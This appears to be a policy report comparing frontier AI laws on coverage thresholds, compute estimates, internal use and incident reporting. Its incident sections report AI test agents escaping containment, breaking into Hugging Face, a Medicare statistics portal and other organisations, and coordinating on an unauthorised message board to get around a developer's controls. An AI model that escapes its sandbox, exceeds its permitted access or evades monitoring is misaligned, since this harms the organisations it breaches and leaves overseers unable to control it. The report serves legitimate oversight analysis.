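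### New leaders and foreign pressure

Changes of leader disrupt AI legislation most before it has passed. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule even though the Assembly had impeached Yoon and voters had elected a president from the rival party in June 2025. In Canada, Trudeau's resignation ended the parliamentary session and killed the unfinished bill that contained both AIDA and privacy reform. Carney's government then chose to reintroduce the privacy reform without the AI part, so the resignation alone doesn't explain why AIDA was not revived.

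A change of prime minister cannot explain Australia's reversals, because Albanese held the office when his government proposed the guardrails, when it dropped them and when it promised new rules. Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, who had championed the guardrails, as industry minister in May 2025, seven months before the plan that dropped them. But Ayres also co-signed the July 2026 promise of mandatory standards, so the change of minister can explain at most the first reversal.

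American pressure has not stopped Australia either. The Trump administration told Parliament in September that it had "serious concerns" about the online safety bill, and the American ambassador objected again in November, but the government went ahead with its deal. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher quoted in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), thought ministers either did not expect a backlash over AI rules or had decided that voters' worries mattered more. The same pressure might work better on a country that depends more on American trade, most obviously Canada. Mondaq describes Canada's strategy as closer to the American model than the European one, but Canadian ministers could have chosen that model for their own reasons.

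Foreign influence can also encourage legislation. Mok argues that South Korea caught the "AI safety bug" by hosting the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that its politicians then wanted to be first. This plausibly explains the timing, since the Assembly passed the act seven months later. But Britain hosted the previous summit and still has no AI law.

### Incidents change bills that already exist

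Australia, the EU and Britain had all promised or begun legislation before the shocking events that people most readily use to explain it. Australia had already promised mandatory standards when it learned of the Medicare breach, and ministers added a frontier regulator within about seven weeks. After ChatGPT's release, EU legislators added to a bill that was already in progress, and British ministers did the same after the Hugging Face attack.

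Where no such bill exists, incidents have mostly led to statements, such as Burnham's four guardrails. South Korea and Japan passed their laws without a comparable accident involving a frontier model. Cho links the Korean act to public alarm about deepfakes. That alarm explains the act's labelling rules but not its duties on frontier AI.

Australia will soon be a test of this explanation. There has been a recent incident and a drafting office is already at work, but ministers also face most of the disputes that slowed the British bill, including the one over copyright. They plan to introduce the legislation in early 2027, and to pass it in the Senate they will again need votes from outside the government.

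## Which developers and models does each set of rules cover?

The EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use training compute to decide which models count as frontier, but the EU's main threshold is a tenth of the others'. Most of the laws also add a second test, such as revenue. A start-up with a very large model and few customers can therefore have the heaviest duties in Europe and only light ones in California.

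### Six ways to draw the line

Britain's promise to regulate the "most powerful" models left open how to measure power. Other governments have used or proposed six kinds of test.

| Test | Example | What it measures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in US laws | The scale of a training run, which the developer can estimate in advance | Dangerous models that were cheap to train |
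| Revenue or spending | $500 million a year in California | Whether a company can afford to comply | Revenue tests miss well-funded companies with few sales |
| Demonstrated capability | The EU's comparison with the most advanced models | What a model can actually do | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
| Number of users | One million a month in a failed Utah bill | How many people a fault could reach | Severe harm by a single user |
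| Designation by an authority | The European Commission's power over models below its threshold | Unusual cases that a formula gets wrong | Models that officials don't know about |
| Use in an essential service | Critical suppliers under Britain's cyber bill | The damage if a model stops working | Misuse by people outside that service |

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the department must review the state's definitions every year and aim for threshold tests that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds meet the first two criteria well. Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but developers can't run them until the model exists.

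A user count suits some risks much better than others. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the Utah bill used one only for child protection plans, which large developers would have had to publish for popular chatbots that children could foreseeably access. A user count makes sense there because harm to children grows with the number of children who use a chatbot. It would be a poor test for biological weapons because one capable user is enough to cause the harm.

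New York's bill originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version dropped the cost test to match California. A fixed sum buys more compute as chips improve, so a cost threshold, unlike a compute threshold, allows more compute over time. But it can also lead to accounting disputes, for example over what a company should charge itself for using its own data centre.

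### How to calculate training compute

A developer that knows the size of its model and of its training data can estimate the compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

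For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but about a third of the 10^26 threshold in the US laws. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, was almost exactly this size. A developer using the same data would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

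Outsiders can make a rough estimate from the hardware instead. If a company runs 16,000 chips for 65 days, and each chip averages 40% of its top speed of 10^15 operations a second, the total is again 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

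The formula also leaves out most of the compute used after the main training run. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the better ones. Generating those answers also takes compute, so a developer close to the threshold needs records that are more accurate than the formula's estimate.

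### Three invented developers

The first company in this comparison is a large laboratory that has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It earns $20 billion a year and has spent $30 billion on AI development in three years. The second is a small firm that has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It earns $30 million a year but has spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money on AI over the same period. The third is a software company with revenue of $800 million a year. It downloads an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It has spent $100 million on AI. All three companies offer their models to customers worldwide.

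| | Large laboratory | Small firm with a very large model | Firm that modifies an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Heavier duties | Heavier duties, unless it shows that its model is an exception | Not covered as a model provider |
| California | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, with lighter duties | Probably not covered |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, with lighter duties | Probably not covered |
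| Illinois, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, with lighter duties | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Very large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Unclear, but the lowest tier at most |
| South Korea | Covered if it also meets the conditions on capability and harm | Possibly not | Probably not |

The rules differ most for the small firm. Its model is far above the EU's threshold, and the EU has no revenue test that would exempt the firm. California reserves its heavier duties for developers that, together with companies under common control, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under California's rules, the firm would have to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. A laboratory owned by a rich parent company would not get this exemption.

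New York and Illinois use the same revenue threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds of all three states "materially identical". But under New York's law, small developers may face little penalty for ignoring their duties, because the main penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* refers only to violations by a "large frontier developer".

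The FRONTIER Act would put the same firm in its middle tier. The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives adds up revenue over 36 months, so the firm's $90 million exceeds the $50 million threshold, and its AI spending is above the required $1 billion. Counting spending is a better way to find companies that can afford an audit, since investors often fund AI laboratories for years before customers do. But a developer has to meet both thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

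The software company's status depends on whether the rules count the original developer's compute toward its total. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The company used far less than a third of 2 × 10^26, which is about 6.7 × 10^25, so the guidelines don't treat it as the provider of a new model.

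Under all the American texts, a model's compute total includes the original training run, so the modified model is a frontier model, but the company that modified it is not necessarily a frontier developer. California and New York require that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, which most naturally means that somebody else's compute does not count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the federal bill leave those words out. They refer to someone who trains a frontier model using compute that meets the specifications, which include the original run, so a regulator could argue that even a light fine-tune makes a company a frontier developer. Courts would probably resist a reading that covered thousands of small companies, and Latham & Watkins' "materially identical" suggests that lawyers don't expect it.

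If the company used more compute for the modification, such as 8 × 10^25 FLOP, it would become a provider in the EU but would still be below the 10^26 threshold on the natural reading of California's law.

Coverage is hardest to predict in South Korea, even for the large laboratory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, but in January 2026 the Korean government believed that no model met its criteria. Either the government did not accept outside estimates, or its conditions on capability and harm excluded models above the compute threshold.

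New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. In Illinois, the framework and audit requirements take effect in January 2028, a year after the rest of the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The federal tiers could still change, because Representative Trahan had not published the full text of her revised bill by the end of November.

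### Who can move the threshold?

Because frontier training runs grow quickly, the power to change a threshold may matter as much as its starting value. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must also align the state's definitions with any federal definition, as far as that fits the purposes of the state law. The New York office that will run the RAISE Act can recommend updates from 2028, and the Illinois agency can do so from 2029.

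The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and take account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. Those improvements make large training runs more common, which is a reason to raise the thresholds, but they also make a run of any given size more capable, which is a reason to lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the thresholds.

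California's legislators expected this problem. They wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### How many models are above each threshold?

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4 in 2023, and few models had passed 10^26. Such counts are estimates because many developers don't publish their compute, and this one is already old given how fast the field moves.

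The number of models above the American threshold should rise quickly. JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028 between 45 and 148 models will exceed the American threshold and between 103 and 306 will exceed the EU's.

They also tried a relative definition, which covers only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. The number of new models it covered stayed at about 14 to 16 a year. Adding a second test, such as revenue, could also keep the number of regulated companies small. The number of companies will grow more slowly than the number of models anyway, since one developer may release several models a year.

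### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the most suitable measure available for a first filter. It correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early, and a high threshold leaves out almost everyone without a very large budget. They think that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results, rather than compute, should determine which safeguards a model needs. The EU's act works roughly like this, because a provider can use test results to argue that its model is an exception. The American state laws have no such procedure.

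Another advantage of compute, according to Heim and Koessler, is that outsiders can verify it. That is true in principle, as the hardware calculation shows, but regulators still depend on what developers tell them.

Sara Hooker, who led a research group at the AI developer Cohere, argues against fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She says the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small recent models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. Heim and Koessler wouldn't rely on compute alone either, so their disagreement with Hooker is mainly about whether a fixed number is good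 enough to decide who gets a closer look.

Later research has mostly supported Hooker's argument. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with worked answers from one of Google's reasoning models. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. They also made the model reason for longer before answering, and it then beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. At the chip speed in the earlier example, that is about 10^19 FLOP, or one ten-millionth of the American threshold.

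The experiment is less alarming than that ratio makes it sound, because the researchers tested mathematics and science questions, not dangerous abilities, and started with a model that had already been expensive to train. But it exposes a gap in the definitions. When a developer modifies an existing model, the American texts count the compute used to train the original. Training a small model on a larger one's answers does not modify the larger model, so the larger model's training compute would probably not count towards the small model's total. The EU's act does count the compute that a developer uses to generate training data, but this is usually tiny compared with the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

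More efficient training causes a slower version of the same problem. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models over time.

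New abilities have usually appeared first in models from the developers that spend the most on training, so a compute threshold gives a government a reasonable chance of learning about them early. That makes compute a sensible trigger for reporting and testing requirements. It is a poor trigger for rules meant to keep a dangerous ability from becoming widely available, because a threshold does little to control how abilities spread after they first appear.

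### Open-weight models

None of these laws bans developers from publishing a model's weights, and none clearly applies lighter rules to open-weight models above the frontier thresholds. The EU exempts open-weight models from some documentation duties, but the exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. South Korea's criteria concern a model's training, capability and potential harm, so publishing the weights probably makes no difference there.

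The three state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That clearly includes offering the weights for download, so the developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases them. The laws' security provisions fit open-weight models less well, because a large developer's safety framework has to explain how it protects "unreleased" weights, which is irrelevant once the weights are published.

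The FRONTIER Act deals more directly than the state laws with a common situation, in which a developer first sells online access to a model and later publishes its weights. The bill lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and any such modification requires a new public report. Under the state laws, it is less clear that publishing a model's unchanged weights makes it a modified version. They leave large developers to explain in their own frameworks when a change is big enough to need another report.

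None of the American texts cover companies that download and run an open-weight model without training it further. This is reasonable for an ordinary business, but it leaves nobody with a developer's duties for the model if the original developer has closed down or is beyond a regulator's reach.

### Models used only inside a company

A law that applies only when a model is released would miss the risks from models that companies use or test internally. A company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Its staff may use the model to write code or help build the next one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from an internal test.

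The state laws apply earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, whether or not it sells that model. California's wording covers a developer that has started a training run and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the responsible office to agree to the change.

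These summaries are confidential. The public report is due only when a model reaches a third party other than an outside evaluator.

The federal bill includes similar quarterly summaries. For the largest companies, it would also require their licensed verification organisations to assess internal use as well as released models. An emergency order could restrict internal use, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

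The EU's rules are weaker on internal use because their duties apply only to models on the market. The act's preamble suggests that the rules do not cover a model used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear how much this excludes. For example, if a model writes most of the code for a company's products, the Commission could argue that it is essential to them. South Korea requires developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, which could include internal use, but no public case has tested this.

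The small firm from the earlier comparison would benefit most from these gaps. If it kept its very large model for its own use, California would require it to report serious incidents, but not to produce a framework, a summary of internal risks or a public report.

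## What would each set of rules require after a serious AI incident?

When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website in June 2026, none of the frontier AI laws then in force clearly required the company to tell Australia. OpenAI sent an email about it 83 days later. A legal deadline would have removed only part of that delay, because the company took most of the 83 days to notice the breach. The laws differ on which events count as incidents and on whether the developer or the victim has to report them.

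### The cases

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. The main one was a research model that only OpenAI could use. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

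OpenAI did not realise at first that its own agents were responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The behaviour behind the attack had already emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

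Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. A set-up mistake had left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic probably found at least some of these breaches when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack.

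In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

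| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | Hugging Face, OpenAI itself and other third parties | Three organisations | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| When it happened | July 2026 | From April 2026 | 19 June 2026, Australian time |
| When the developer knew | About 20 July | Probably July | By 12 August |
| When the developer reported it | To the European Commission before the public announcement of 21 July | To the European Commission before the public announcement of 30 July | To Services Australia on 10 September |

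The Medicare breach was one of many incidents in which OpenAI's agents did something nobody intended. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its agents had accessed at least five Australian government websites.

### Which of these events would be reportable?

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that copies some health statistics probably causes none of these. The Code of Practice is broader, because its Measure 9.3 also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description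 well. It is doubtful that the Medicare breach qualifies, because it did little damage and happened in Australia.

The Code binds only companies that signed it. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that Meta has also disclosed an incident in which a model showed it could attack on its own. Because Meta refused to sign the Code, it has to work out from the act alone which incidents are serious enough to report.

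California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least tens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to bring out that behaviour does not count.

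The Hugging Face attack might come under the fourth kind, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and coordinated on a message board it had not authorised. OpenAI could reply that it was testing their hacking skills with safeguards reduced, so the test was meant to elicit some rule-breaking. But it was testing attacks on a target, not deception of its own staff, so the exception seems a poor fit. The Medicare agent deceived nobody at OpenAI, as far as anyone has reported, and injured nobody. California's law was in force that day but probably didn't require a report of the incident.

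Similar doubts would probably arise under the New York and Illinois laws from January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, also counts loss of control as a critical safety incident. A broad reading would cover all three cases, but a developer might argue that an agent was disobedient, not out of control, if it used forbidden means to answer the question it was given.

Under Britain's cyber bill, the test is instead how badly an attack affects a regulated service. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that the government had broadened this test by adding to the data providers must consider. If a breach like the Medicare one happened in Britain, it might still fall outside the test, because the bill covers health services but may not cover a government website that publishes statistics about them. The website in the Medicare breach also kept working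 until officials took it offline.

### Who must report, and how fast?

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Who can investigate | Power to stop the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with Measure 9.3 of the Code | Provider of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cyber breach | The Commission (Articles 91 and 92) | Yes, for models on the market (Article 93) |
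| California, section 22757.13 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | The attorney general, who can sue (section 22757.15) | No |
| New York, General Business Law, article 44-B (not in force until January 2027) | Frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours | The new state office; the attorney general can sue | No |
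| UK cyber bill, clause 15 at committee stage (not yet law) | The organisation attacked, to its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | Notice in 24 hours, report in 72 | The regulator; ministers could gather information under the AI clause | No |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (proposed) | Frontier developer, to the federal government | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger | The Commerce Department | Yes, by emergency order |

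Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) gives the British deadlines, which look the strictest. They apply to the victim of the attack, and the developer whose agent carried it out would have no deadline.

One exception is that the bill covers data centres that a company runs only for its own use, if they have a capacity of at least 10 megawatts, according to Mondaq. OpenAI's agents compromised OpenAI's own systems before they reached Hugging Face. If those systems had been in a British data centre of this kind, OpenAI might have had to report the incident because its own systems were compromised.

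The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would also require technology providers to notify customers of significant incidents. None of the other rules similarly requires developers to warn the organisation their agent has attacked.

### The Medicare case against the clock

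OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The table uses that as the date of discovery, which is generous to the company because it may have known sooner.

| Deadline | Would have passed on | OpenAI's email was late by | Did the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (UK bill) | 13 August | 28 days | No. It was not law, and the duty would have been on the website's operator |
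| 72 hours (New York, FRONTIER Act) | 15 August | 26 days | No. Neither was in force |
| 5 days (EU Code, cyber breach) | 17 August | 24 days | Doubtful. The victim was outside the EU and the model was unreleased |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 days | Probably not. The breach fits none of the four kinds of incident |

OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines. Meeting them might not have helped Australia, because the reports would have gone to authorities in Brussels, California, New York or Washington. Services Australia would have had to rely on those authorities to pass on a warning.

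The larger problem is that 54 of the 83 days passed before the date in OpenAI's records, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that period. OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might never have found out without the company's email.

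OpenAI handled another breach much better because it was monitoring its models. Kwon told the same hearing that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this had let it alert the state of New South Wales to that breach within 48 hours, which would have met New York's deadline. A duty to monitor agents during tests might therefore help victims more than cutting a reporting deadline from fifteen days to three.

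The Australian government then added further delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. A text message from the minister's office suggests that staff thought to tell the institute partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

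Whether a notice is on time also depends on when the deadline starts to run. The British bill counts from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. A 24-hour notice would have been about three days late if Services Australia became aware when its staff read the email, but on time if it became aware when they confirmed the problem. Staff also rated the incident "low" in impact, so the duty to notify might not have applied.

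### Why did the existing arrangements fall short?

OpenAI explained that it wanted more facts before speaking to those affected. Kwon told the inquiry that this had been wrong and that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical staff rather than ministers.

It is reasonable to want the facts before reporting an incident, and several of the rules allow for this. Under the EU's Code, developers submit a short initial report, then updates and a final report. The British bill separates the first notice from the fuller report. California's law has a single deadline, which may explain why it allows more time.

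Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and that the way it did so was also unacceptable. His government set up a taskforce to examine the breach and whether anyone had committed a crime. Australian law already bans computer intrusion, as IT Pro notes, so the incident may have been illegal even though no AI law required a report. But it is unclear whether that law applies to a company whose model acted against its wishes. The law also punishes the intrusion, not late reporting, and relying on it would be a slow way to get developers to report incidents promptly.

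The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting in Australia and elsewhere. Kwon said a legal framework would set "clear expectations", whereas the company had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary reports. OpenAI had also set itself a timetable for disclosing incidents publicly. In September, an Australian official cited news reports that it allowed six business days for incidents that were ready to disclose and 12 business days for those that needed a minor investigation. The 12-day period is longer than California's 15 calendar days.

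There is some evidence that voluntary reporting works. OpenAI and Anthropic both went to the European Commission first in July, and OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack about a day after it found out. But Hugging Face had already noticed and disclosed the attack, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role quiet for long. Medicare's operators, by contrast, had noticed nothing. Australia depended completely on voluntary reporting in that case, and it failed.

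Officials can also have reasons to keep an incident quiet. While Services Australia was still investigating, its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both agreed. That may have been sensible while the portal was vulnerable, but it shows that the public may not hear about an incident even when a company must report it to a government. California's incident reports, for example, are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one about Hugging Face.

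### Near misses and outside checks

The signs OpenAI missed in May and June would not have triggered any of these deadlines. Under the EU's Code, near misses matter mainly as background to a serious incident report. California's regular summaries of internal risks might mention a model that tried to escape from a test, but only if the developer's own assessment covered it. Miller expects that companies in Britain will report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

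TechRadar reports that researchers attributed an attack on RubyGems, a public software library, to a swarm of OpenAI agents. More than 2,000 malicious packages were uploaded in May, but the link to OpenAI became public only months later. If the attribution is right, the uploads were themselves a reportable event under some definitions, and a regulator who heard about them in May could have asked OpenAI what it had changed before the July tests.

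If developers had to report every near miss, they could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, because agents take so many unexpected steps. A narrower rule might cover only cases in which an agent got past a security control, whether or not it then reached anyone else's systems. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had something to report in May, but a developer would not have to report an agent that merely skipped a code review.

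Outside investigators have examined the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI set the scope. It asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, which they published on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis, more than twice as long as OpenAI's report, describes how the agents worked together. The period they were given excluded the missed warnings of May and June, leaving OpenAI to give its own account of those.

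No law in force would have given METR a wider brief. Until August, the European Commission had no power to appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. No state audit requirement is in force yet, and the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, rather than investigate what went wrong in a particular week.

Employees could also give early warnings. In the Medicare case, some OpenAI staff knew about the breach at least four weeks before Australia did. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code protects certain safety employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. It probably would not have covered someone who told the Australian government about a low-impact breach.

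Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act. This protection also does not obviously cover a leak to the Australian government. Neither the FRONTIER Act as introduced nor the British bill protects developers' staff who blow the whistle.

### Who could have stopped the tests?

Only the European Commission can already order a frontier developer to restrict or withdraw a model, under Article 93 of the AI Act. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal, so there was nothing to withdraw. The Commission could have demanded other safety measures if the act applied to the tests, but lawyers disagree about whether it did.

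The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover internal tests, but only if the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three cases did enough damage to meet the bill's definition of catastrophic. After the Hugging Face case, the Secretary might have argued that the next escape could be far worse, but the Medicare breach alone would have fallen far short of justifying an order.

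British ministers rejected a general kill switch for AI when Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed one as an amendment to the cyber bill. The government answered that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere. Yet Howse reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The two positions are compatible if ministers want to cut off a particular system rather than AI in general, but they had published no such power by early December.

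According to Hunton, the bill would let ministers respond to a cyber threat to national security by telling regulators and regulated organisations to monitor their systems more closely or separate high-risk networks from the rest. Ministers could therefore make a hospital disconnect a system that a rogue agent was attacking, but the agent's developer could leave the agent running.

In the TechRadar article, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that a kill switch would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents or the RubyGems uploads. A large organisation uses thousands of models and services, and shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. The executive thinks companies should instead know what each agent can reach and be able to cut off its access separately.

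That is good advice for a company that uses agents, and a fair objection to a switch for the whole country. The objection is weaker against an order for one developer to suspend one series of tests, because hospitals and banks would keep running. The main difficulty with such an order is timing. OpenAI did not know during the Hugging Face attack that its own agents were carrying it out, so no official could have told it to stop them. An order could have helped in May if someone had been required to report the first escapes. It could also have helped after 20 July by keeping similar tests on hold until an outsider had checked the repairs.

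## Can a country regulate developers based abroad?

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so other governments that promise to regulate them would mostly be regulating foreign companies. A government can lawfully regulate foreign companies that sell to its residents, but whether they comply depends largely on how much they would lose by leaving its market. In 2026, Britain found that access to these companies' models can also depend on White House decisions.

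### Legal reach and practical reach

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it to keep the technical documentation and deal with the AI Office, unless the model is open-weight and without systemic risk. Britain's cyber bill would use a narrower legal basis, the supply of essential services, to cover foreign companies that regulators designate as critical suppliers. Countries can also claim jurisdiction over harm on their own territory, as hacking laws often do when the target computer is there.

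Enforcing a law abroad is much harder than applying it there. British officials cannot search an office in San Francisco without American consent, and American courts generally won't collect another country's fines. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. The American company had built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, and the authority complained that earlier fines elsewhere in Europe had not changed its conduct. Clearview had no office in the EU and said it had no customers there, so it had little to lose by ignoring the fines.

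Frontier developers have much more to lose. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to training on their data. The regulator got these changes before it fined OpenAI, because the company wanted its Italian users back.

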